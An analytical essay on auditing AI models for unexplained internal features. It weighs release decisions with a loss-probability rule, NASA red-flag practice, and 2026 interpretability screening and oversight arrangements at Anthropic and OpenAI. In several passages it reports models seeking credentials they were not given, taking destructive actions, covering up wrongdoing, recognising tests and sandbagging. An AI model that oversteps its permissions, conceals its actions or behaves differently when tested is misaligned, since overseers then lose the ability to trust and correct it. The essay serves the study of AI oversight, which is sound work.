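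In the most realistic model organisms, activation oracles pointed to the planted quirk only about 11% of the time. If a general search with a tool that weak finds nothing, the result could not justify releasing the model in the second case. An auditor investigating one known feature has an easier task, because she knows where to look and can change the feature's strength to see what it does.

The investigation may also end without an answer. Jeffrey finds a similar problem in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates admits that inquiry might not lead to knowledge but insists on inquiring anyway. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand. For an auditor, an answer is seldom worth that much more than the effort. If a perfect test has only a one-in-five chance of working, its value in the second case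 falls from 0.97B to about 0.19B, and the losses from a long delay could easily exceed that.

She can also approve the model for limited uses while she investigates. Suppose barring it from running commands reduces L from 100B to 10B and preserves 60% of the benefit. The restricted model is then worth 0.6B − 0.3B = 0.3B, so approving it is better than rejecting it. Rejection makes sense mainly when no restriction leaves a worthwhile product and nobody has a test that is good and quick enough to change the decision.

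### Estimating the harm before knowing the meaning

The rule needs a value for L, and an auditor may have to estimate it without knowing what the feature represents. She can base the estimate on when the feature is active, how much it changes the model's behaviour, and what the model is allowed to do.

The auditor measures the feature's effect by intervening on it and comparing the results with matched controls. In the earlier file-deletion example, the effect specific to the feature was 12 percentage points. She should also test the feature at the highest strength it reaches in ordinary use, since an average can hide a few extreme cases.

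She then runs the model on records of realistic work to see how often the feature is active and what the model is doing at the time. Suppose customers run 10,000 sessions a day and the feature is active in one in a thousand, or ten a day. If it raises the chance of a deletion by 12 percentage points in each of those sessions, it would cause a little over one extra deletion a day. An effect of the same size would matter much less if the feature were active only while the model wrote poems.

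The harm from each deletion depends on the model's permissions. A deletion is a nuisance if the model can reach only one programmer's working files and the company has backups, but it could kill someone if the model can reach the only copy of a hospital's allergy records.

Permissions are especially useful to an auditor because she can read them in full, unlike the model's internals. A model that can only send text to one user can't delete that user's files, whatever its features represent, though its advice may still do harm. But someone has to enforce the limit from outside the model. Claude Mythos Preview looked for credentials it hadn't been given, so an auditor who assumed it would use only the ones it had been given would have set L too low.

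Feature 14325 in Gemma 2 2B has a large effect on the model's probabilities, but in a small model with no tools, the worst result is usually a bad answer. In a model that controls machinery, a feature with the same effect would deserve an investigation even if it had a reassuring label.

These estimates cover only the situations the auditor has tested, so she would rate a feature with a secret trigger as harmless. This is another reason to give weight to permissions, which limit the damage in situations she has not thought of.

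### Unexplained failures in spaceflight

Spacecraft engineers often have to decide whether to launch after a failure they can't explain. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, developed a method for making this decision and used it on missions including Viking, Voyager and Galileo. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes how engineers give every reported failure two separate ratings.

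Engineers first rate how severe the failure's effect would have been in flight, as negligible (1), significant (2) or major (3). They ignore redundancy, so a spare part on the spacecraft doesn't lower the rating. The second rating combines how well they understand the cause with how confident they are in the fix.

| | The fix will prevent a recurrence | The failure might recur |
|---|---|---|
| Cause known | 1 | 3 |
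| Cause unknown | 2 | 4 |

A report is a "red flag" if its severity is 2 or 3 and its second rating is 3 or 4. So an unexplained failure is not a red flag if the engineers are confident it won't recur, for instance because they replaced the faulty part with one of a different design. A serious failure with a doubtful fix is a red flag even if it is fully explained.

A mission can still launch with a red flag. The engineers write down the symptom, cause, effect, possible impact on the mission and corrective action, along with their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The project manager must sign this statement, and it is discussed again in later reviews. NASA says red flags make up under 5% of all reports, few enough for managers to read. It also requires an assessment of all the red flags together, since several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one.

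JPL has people who did not build the hardware review the ratings. According to NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, the project's system engineers review every report with an unknown cause, even if it is not a red flag. On one unnamed mission, independent reviewers changed the risk ratings of 25% of the reports contractors submitted, and about a quarter of the changed reports were significant or red-flag cases. This is only one mission, but it suggests that an auditor should not simply adopt a developer's rating of a feature.

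NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has a stricter definition of a red flag. In *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards*, Leitner (2019) counts a failure report as a red flag if engineers can't determine or correct the root cause, can't verify that the failure happened, or can't reproduce it. An unknown cause is therefore enough, however severe the failure. The investigators must record what they tried, which explanations are still possible and whether any risk remains. The project's risk board then decides what to do about that risk, so even under this definition an unknown cause doesn't lead to automatic rejection.

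The 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission shows that leaving a fault unexplained can be both sensible and dangerous. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, recalls that his software team saw the fault before landing but couldn't reproduce it. They gave it a low priority and concentrated on the software for entering the atmosphere and landing. On Mars the fault came back, and the spacecraft's computer reset itself. Each reset postponed the rest of that day's work but did not lose data already collected.

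Engineers on Earth repeated the same activities in a laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. A low-priority task that handled weather data was holding a resource that a high-priority task needed. Medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the weather task, so it couldn't finish and release the resource. Another task detected that the high-priority task had missed its deadline and triggered the reset. The team changed a setting so that a task holding a resource needed by a higher-priority task would temporarily receive the higher priority. They tested the change thoroughly and sent it to Mars.

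Reeves insists that his team had its priorities right, because safeguards in the software limited what a fault of this kind could do. He was defending his own decision after the spacecraft had survived, but the safeguards were real, and the team had tested whether the spacecraft could go through several resets during the descent. They hadn't tested the conditions that brought the fault back, because data rates and scientific activity on Mars were higher than the best case they had planned for. An auditor whose test texts are less extreme than those the model receives in real use could miss a harmful feature in the same way.

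Engineers also reassess old problems before a dangerous step. *Mission Operations Assurance* (Faris, 2009) describes a review before the Stardust spacecraft returned its sample capsule to Earth. Reviewers went back to every risk that had remained at launch, including red flags and failures nobody had been able to verify, and rated likelihood and consequence separately from 1 to 5. One electronic part could have released the capsule too early and caused a hard landing. They rated this 5 for consequence but 1 for likelihood, partly because the card containing the part would operate for only about 50 minutes during the mission. Similarly, an auditor should rate a feature again when a developer gives the model new permissions, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

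The same slides describe a worse outcome, in which NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter when it reached Mars in 1999. Its navigators had noticed that the effects of its thruster firings didn't match the spacecraft team's figures, but nobody filed a report. Someone has to record an unexplained discrepancy and find out how much it matters, even though the discrepancy itself is no reason to abandon a mission.

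The red-flag system only partly applies to features. JPL's engineers start with something that has failed, whereas most unexplained features have not caused a failure. An auditor who opened a report on each one would have thousands, so she should rate severity first and investigate only the features that could do serious harm. She will also rarely be able to rule out a fault recurring, since another part of the model may take over a feature's role after it is removed. Unlike a spacecraft, a model may also conceal its faults.

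A JPL project manager who signs off on a risk mostly endangers the project's own mission, but an AI developer's executive may be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have no say in the decision. There is therefore a good case for also requiring the signature of someone accountable to those people.

### Does a large enough loss condemn every model?

Some people fear that an advanced model could kill everyone. If that loss is infinite, pL exceeds B however small p is, and the rule seems to prohibit every release.

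If the possible loss is unlimited, the auditor's evidence no longer matters. No audit can reduce p to exactly zero, so the rule would reject a model with no suspicious features as firmly as one with many. But withholding the model also has a tiny chance of an unlimited loss, since the model might have helped to stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. The calculation then has an unlimited loss on both sides and gives no answer. Jeffrey notes that Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes faith worthwhile, also depends on multiplying a small probability by a huge value.

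An auditor might ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This is close to the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Jeffrey objects that a person who follows it acts as if nature were an intelligent opponent who wanted to hurt her. But he grants that extreme caution is sometimes right, though he says nobody has explained when. It is plausibly right when there is a real opponent. If an outsider may have planted a harmful feature in the training data, the auditor has good reason to prepare for the worst trigger he could have chosen, though she has much less reason to do so for a feature that nobody planted.

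If the loss is large but limited, finding a feature changes the verdict only if it moves p across the threshold B/L. In the invented example, finding the suspicious feature raises p from 1% to about 3%, which changes the verdict only if L is between about 33 and 100 times B. If L is smaller, the developer should release the model anyway, and if it is larger, the developer should have withheld the model before the auditor found anything. Higher stakes lower the threshold but don't make weak evidence stronger. In another example, the mere presence of unexplained features raised the estimate from 2% to 2.02%, which would change the verdict only if L were between 49.5 and 50 times B.

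The objection still has force when the loss is limited but enormous. If L is a million times B, p has to be below one in a million. An auditor who starts with p at 1% would need checks that together miss no more than about one harmful model in 10,000, even if they never raised a false alarm. Four independent checks that each missed 10% of harmful models would be enough, but concealment could defeat all four at once. No auditor can currently show that her checks meet this standard.

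Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way. A developer that thinks its model could cause a comparable disaster should have to state, before release, the highest risk it would accept and show how it knows that the actual risk is lower. If it can't, the case for withholding the model is strong, but it would be just as strong if the auditor had found no unexplained features. The developer could weaken that case by restricting what the model can do, which lowers L for every feature, including those that nobody has found.

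## What have developers, evaluators and regulators done in practice?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted, halted or delayed a model on safety grounds, and both companies gave their reasons in public.

| Model | Decision | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Access for selected partners only | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Release halted | Unauthorised behaviour |
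| Anthropic's next model (November) | Training delayed by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

None of these reasons is an unexplained feature. Companies don't publish everything they consider, so an internal finding could have stopped a model without being reported. But Anthropic publishes a good deal about what it finds inside its models, so readers can compare its release decisions with those findings.

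### What Anthropic looks for inside its models

In Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, 32 of the roughly 245 pages cover white-box analyses, which study the model's internals. These include a routine that flags training sessions in which features for concerns such as deception are unusually strong. The sessions used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

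Anthropic also used model internals to check its behavioural tests. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with customers, without writing anything about being tested. Anthropic looked for internal signs of this unspoken awareness and inhibited them in experiments. If a model behaves worse when its awareness of the test is suppressed, it behaved well in the ordinary test partly because it recognised the test. A further study looked for cases during training in which the model's internal processing concerned how its work would be graded but its output did not mention grading.

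The screening routine has since become standard. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 refers to the Mythos Preview card for the method. Anthropic chose features by comparing contrasting pairs of examples for a fixed set of concepts, including unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview methods, lists some of the feature labels from that model, including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

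Every feature on such a list has a label, because Anthropic chose it for its meaning. An unlabelled feature like 14325 in Gemma 2 2B could never trigger the screen, however strong it became. The screen therefore searches for known concerns, and a model that pursued a hidden objective through features nobody had labelled could pass it.

Anthropic could extend the screen to every feature in its dictionary, but its staff would then have far too much to read. Suppose the dictionary had 65,536 entries, as Wu and Che's does, and the screen flagged any feature whose peak strength in a session was in the top 1% for that feature. An ordinary session would then produce as many as 655 flags on average. Choosing features by label keeps the number of flags manageable and helps staff know what to look for in each flagged session, but it leaves the unexplained part of the model unscreened.

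### From findings to release decisions

Anthropic was worried enough about early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities that, for the first time, it held a model for 24 hours of alignment review before letting its own staff use it widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and the first version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

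Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic says it decided against general release largely because of these abilities. It instead offered the model to a number of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. This is a clear case of a model being approved only for limited uses because of what it could do.

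Anthropic did not cite any internal finding as a reason for restricting access to Mythos Preview, though the word "largely" leaves room for other reasons. It stated explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, did not require the restriction. The white-box analyses had found some troubling results, including features for wrongdoing that were active while the model covered up what it had done. Yet Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had trained, by essentially all available measures. It also warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

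Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the restriction had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. In a public reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints, he said that models of this class existed in February but did not become generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. Anthropic strengthened the protection around the models before their general release, but did not have to explain their internal features first.

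By June, Anthropic had a more specific internal finding about the next model in the line, Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic concluded from studying its internals that it knew it was overstepping when it did this. A more cautious reading is only that features associated with transgression were active at the time. On either reading, Anthropic could explain the finding, and it was worrying. In behavioural tests, however, Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and did better than most earlier Claude models, and Anthropic released it.

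A feature with a disturbing label and a matching behaviour did not stop that release, so a feature with no label would hardly have done so. Anthropic learned more from the internal evidence about how the bad actions came about, but it estimated how often they happened by watching what the model did. For Claude Opus 5, it also estimated this from behaviour, reporting unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal, and the monitoring found no evasion of oversight.

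*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises this reliance on behaviour. It argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods warrant, for three reasons. Reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. And the models that grade the results come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The first two objections are good reasons to look inside a model. As the essay accepts, none of the three shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

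### The Risk Reports

While system cards cover single models, Anthropic's Risk Reports set out its overall argument that the danger from its models is acceptable. Interpretability seems to play a modest role in the February 2026 report, judging by its table of contents. Anthropic placed "exploratory interpretability investigations" under one of seven headings in a single part of the argument, alongside model organism exercises, tests of sabotage skills and studies of whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. The investigations take up about a page, and the word "exploratory" suggests that Anthropic treats them as tentative evidence.

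Anthropic published the next report on 14 August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the argument about misalignment is formal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release. A developer can leave a model unreleased for many reasons, so this alone is not evidence that Anthropic rejected it.

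The Next Web considers a different disclosure the most serious in the report. For eleven months, filters that should have stopped the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on the chats of Anthropic's contractors. An auditor could have studied the models' features without discovering this, because the fault lay in how the company operated its safeguards. She would have had to check whether the filters were switched on.

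thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for revealing alarming things that it was not obliged to reveal. He adds the condition that it must not be silently leaving out the worst.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, each with its own supporting claims. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 later in the year, Anthropic updated the argument by going through the claims and stating what the new model changed. According to thezvi, greater capability had weakened supporting claims 3.4 and 4.4, and therefore claims 3 and 4. Anthropic kept its rating of "low" because it believed it had more evidence than the conclusion needed.

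That argument can be sound if the other claims still hold when one fails. But here the growth in the model's abilities weakened several claims at once. thezvi worries that a company arguing this way could dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. He tentatively agrees, however, that the risk from misalignment is still low.

thezvi disagrees more sharply about a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger measures if its models compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that nobody with this estimate could confidently rule out a factor of 2. The day after the release, Anthropic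 acknowledged in documents for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

thezvi repeatedly asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and finds no answer. This is a fair complaint about capability tests, which at least produce scores. It applies with more force to internal evidence, for which Anthropic has no comparable threshold in the release decisions described above. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a strange feature would ever have counted against a model.

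METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports as an outside organization. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers that section of the February report, METR explains that it saw five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to tell readers wherever its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. A reviewer could use this material to test the company's reasoning, but not to discover a feature that the company had missed.

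thezvi reports that METR, in later work, questioned the Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. These views are consistent, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion. A gap in the developer's case, such as an unexplained feature, is therefore a reason for an auditor to seek better evidence before reaching a different verdict.

### OpenAI's reviews and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different checks for each stage a model reaches, with a safety review before each stage. During research, the company confines the model to a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which the model should not be able to reach other systems. Before and during use by its own staff, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When customers get the model, the company adds safeguards against misuse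 and misalignment on a larger scale.

These reviews are based on whether the model's behaviour is aligned. Each stage serves as a test for the next, since the company can observe a confined model before giving it access to real systems. This helps an auditor who can't explain a feature, because she can learn what the model does with it while the possible harm is still small. The weakness is that a model may behave well only because it is in a sandbox.

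OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, so the reason was again what the model did. Of the year's decisions, this is the closest to a rejection, but in audit terms it is a hold, because OpenAI said it was holding the model back until it meets safety standards.

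OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

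A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so whether an unexplained feature delayed a model would depend on the developer's argument for safety. Such a feature might undermine the claim "we have looked inside and found no deception", but it would not undermine an argument based on confinement and monitoring.

### A delay before there was anything to inspect

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. He wanted the company to hold itself to a higher standard. The early training would move from November to January, and technical staff would spend the extra six weeks on safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of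 advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic was also setting up new computing systems to protect its models from theft, and it paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

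The postponed model had no features yet, so a feature cannot have been the reason for postponing it. The decision resembles the general argument for caution, which applies to every large model regardless of what an audit might find.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing". He says it also depends on how carefully the developer trains the model and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He does not say that an unexplained component is enough to make something look wrong.

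Dario Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and believes that good choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even the best current practice is far from adequate. They disagree about whether anyone should be building frontier models at the current pace.

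### Should interpretability be a condition of release?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued for inspecting models' internals, mainly because a model that deceives people may not show it in its behaviour. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, and he hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027.

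A year later, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that it is a mistake to require an explanation of a model's internals before anyone may deploy it. They accept that internal evidence can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. They write mainly about fields such as health care, credit, employment and criminal justice.

They argue that nobody can approve a model in general, because its abilities vary sharply between tasks that look alike. They cite an experiment in which AI improved business consultants' work on many tasks. On one complex managerial task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not. A hospital could not tell from an explanation of a model's mechanisms alone which of its own tasks the model would help with and which are beyond the model's abilities.

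Konrad and colleagues also argue that societies already rely on experts whose minds nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without knowing how her brain reaches decisions. It relies on her training and examinations, monitors her results, and can withdraw her permission to operate, and patients can sue. Konrad and colleagues want AI deployments to face the same kind of scrutiny and list six requirements.

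| Requirement | Problem it answers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a stated domain | Ability varies across similar tasks | Share of actual queries that fall inside the domain |
| Independent checks | The developer's own evidence may be incomplete or biased | A check that applies to each output |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | A statistically valid plan for surveillance |
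| Accountability | Somebody must answer for harm | A named responsible party |
| A right to contest | Affected people notice errors that evaluators miss | An appeal route with recorded response times and outcomes |
| Revocation | New evidence should be able to change the decision | Triggers set in advance and a named decision-maker |

Each requirement gets a score of 1 if the deployment meets and documents it and 0 if not. The overall result for a deployment d is the lowest of the six:

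VC(d) = min(v₁(d), v₂(d), …, v₆(d))

Konrad and colleagues judge a proposed deployment by its lowest score on any requirement, rather than its average, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to sort patients by urgency and meets every requirement except monitoring. Its average is 5/6, but its lowest score is 0, so it may not proceed until it has a monitoring plan. Even a perfect score only allows the responsible institution to consider the deployment.

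An explanation of the model's internals is not among the six. An unexplained feature could still matter under this scheme, for example if it gave evaluators a reason to doubt their checks, but it would not block a deployment on its own. The scheme is therefore close to the presumption against rejection, but the presumption applies only after a long list of conditions is met.

Konrad and colleagues also cite evidence that understanding a model may not help to control it. In one clinical study, there was a 53-point gap between detecting hazard information in a model's internals and the model acting on it in its answers, so the model could represent a danger without warning anyone. On steering benchmarks, prompting and further training beat SAE-based methods. These results count against relying on internal evidence alone. They are consistent with Mythos Preview's credential search, during which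 a feature for risky code was active but the model continued.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, while a fault in a model appears in every copy. Examiners also have much in common with surgeons and know roughly how a person who passes the examination is likely to behave in the operating theatre, but they have no such familiarity with language models. The surveillance meant to replace explanation is often absent too. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a prospective post-market study.

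They acknowledge that concealment is the hardest problem for their proposal. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83 at telling records of tests from records of real use, where guessing would score 0.5 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Other research shows that models can be prompted or trained to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

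Their remedy is to use several kinds of evaluator, fix the criteria beforehand and publish any disagreements. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead a doctor, a statistician and a government inspector in the same way if all three judge it by its answers. Internal evidence is one of the few sources likely to fail in different ways from the model's answers, so it is most useful in the situation that worried Amodei.

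The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei wanted a scan that finds particular faults, to be used alongside other methods. He did not ask for an explanation of every feature, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since put less effort into complete understanding. Konrad and colleagues count internal inspection as one of four kinds of evidence, along with behavioural tests, independent review, and advice from experts and affected people. They and Amodei would disagree about a powerful general-purpose agent whose work nobody can fully check. Konrad and colleagues would have to say that it fails the requirement of independent checks and should stay off the market. Amodei might allow it if a reliable scan found no faults. No such scan exists yet, so both arguments currently support restricting that agent to work people can check.

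### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit. Konrad and colleagues summarise these duties as risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after the product reaches the market. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. A person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

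These provisions are about explaining decisions. A bank could meet the last of them by telling an applicant that the system gave great weight to her missed payments, even if the bank didn't know what any of the model's internal features represent. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It does not require them to explain every internal component before they can sell the model.

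California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) describes how the company's practices fit both this law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks, remains the foundation and goes further than the law in places.

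Amodei's proposals for American legislation would be stricter. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI builds its successors, and a slower pace of frontier development. Ortutay reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The trigger is capability, which regulators can measure far better than how much of a model is unexplained.

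### What auditors can see

An auditor can investigate an unexplained feature only if the developer allows it. In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss too much. They recommended access to the model's weights and activations, and to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To protect trade secrets, they suggested measures such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

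In November 2026, OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work in a secure environment on its site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they may see saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. With this access, an auditor could do much of the work needed to investigate a strange feature, including comparing versions of the model to find when the feature appeared.

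Goodfire, the company that published Cammarata's essay on neurons, has the job closest to that. Its researchers will analyse models during training runs. Goodfire will publish findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff. Goodfire will therefore act partly as a consultant helping to fix the model, which is useful but different from giving an independent verdict on it.

Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

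1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An auditor could confirm the first three from training records and behaviour. The fourth may need internal evidence if models reason without writing out the steps. None of the four requires explaining all of a model's features.

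The main complaints about the programme concern access to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scope is very narrow and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups has access to the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

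An assessor investigating a suspicious feature could be hindered more by not speaking to the developer's engineers than by lacking another set of activations. An engineer may know that a batch of training data was odd, or that somebody dropped a test after a bad result, and an assessor who never speaks to her may not know which records to request. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

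One strong protection in the terms is that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may describe how the removal affects its report. Readers can then treat OpenAI's silence as evidence, because they can see where it chose not to comment on something it was in a position to know.
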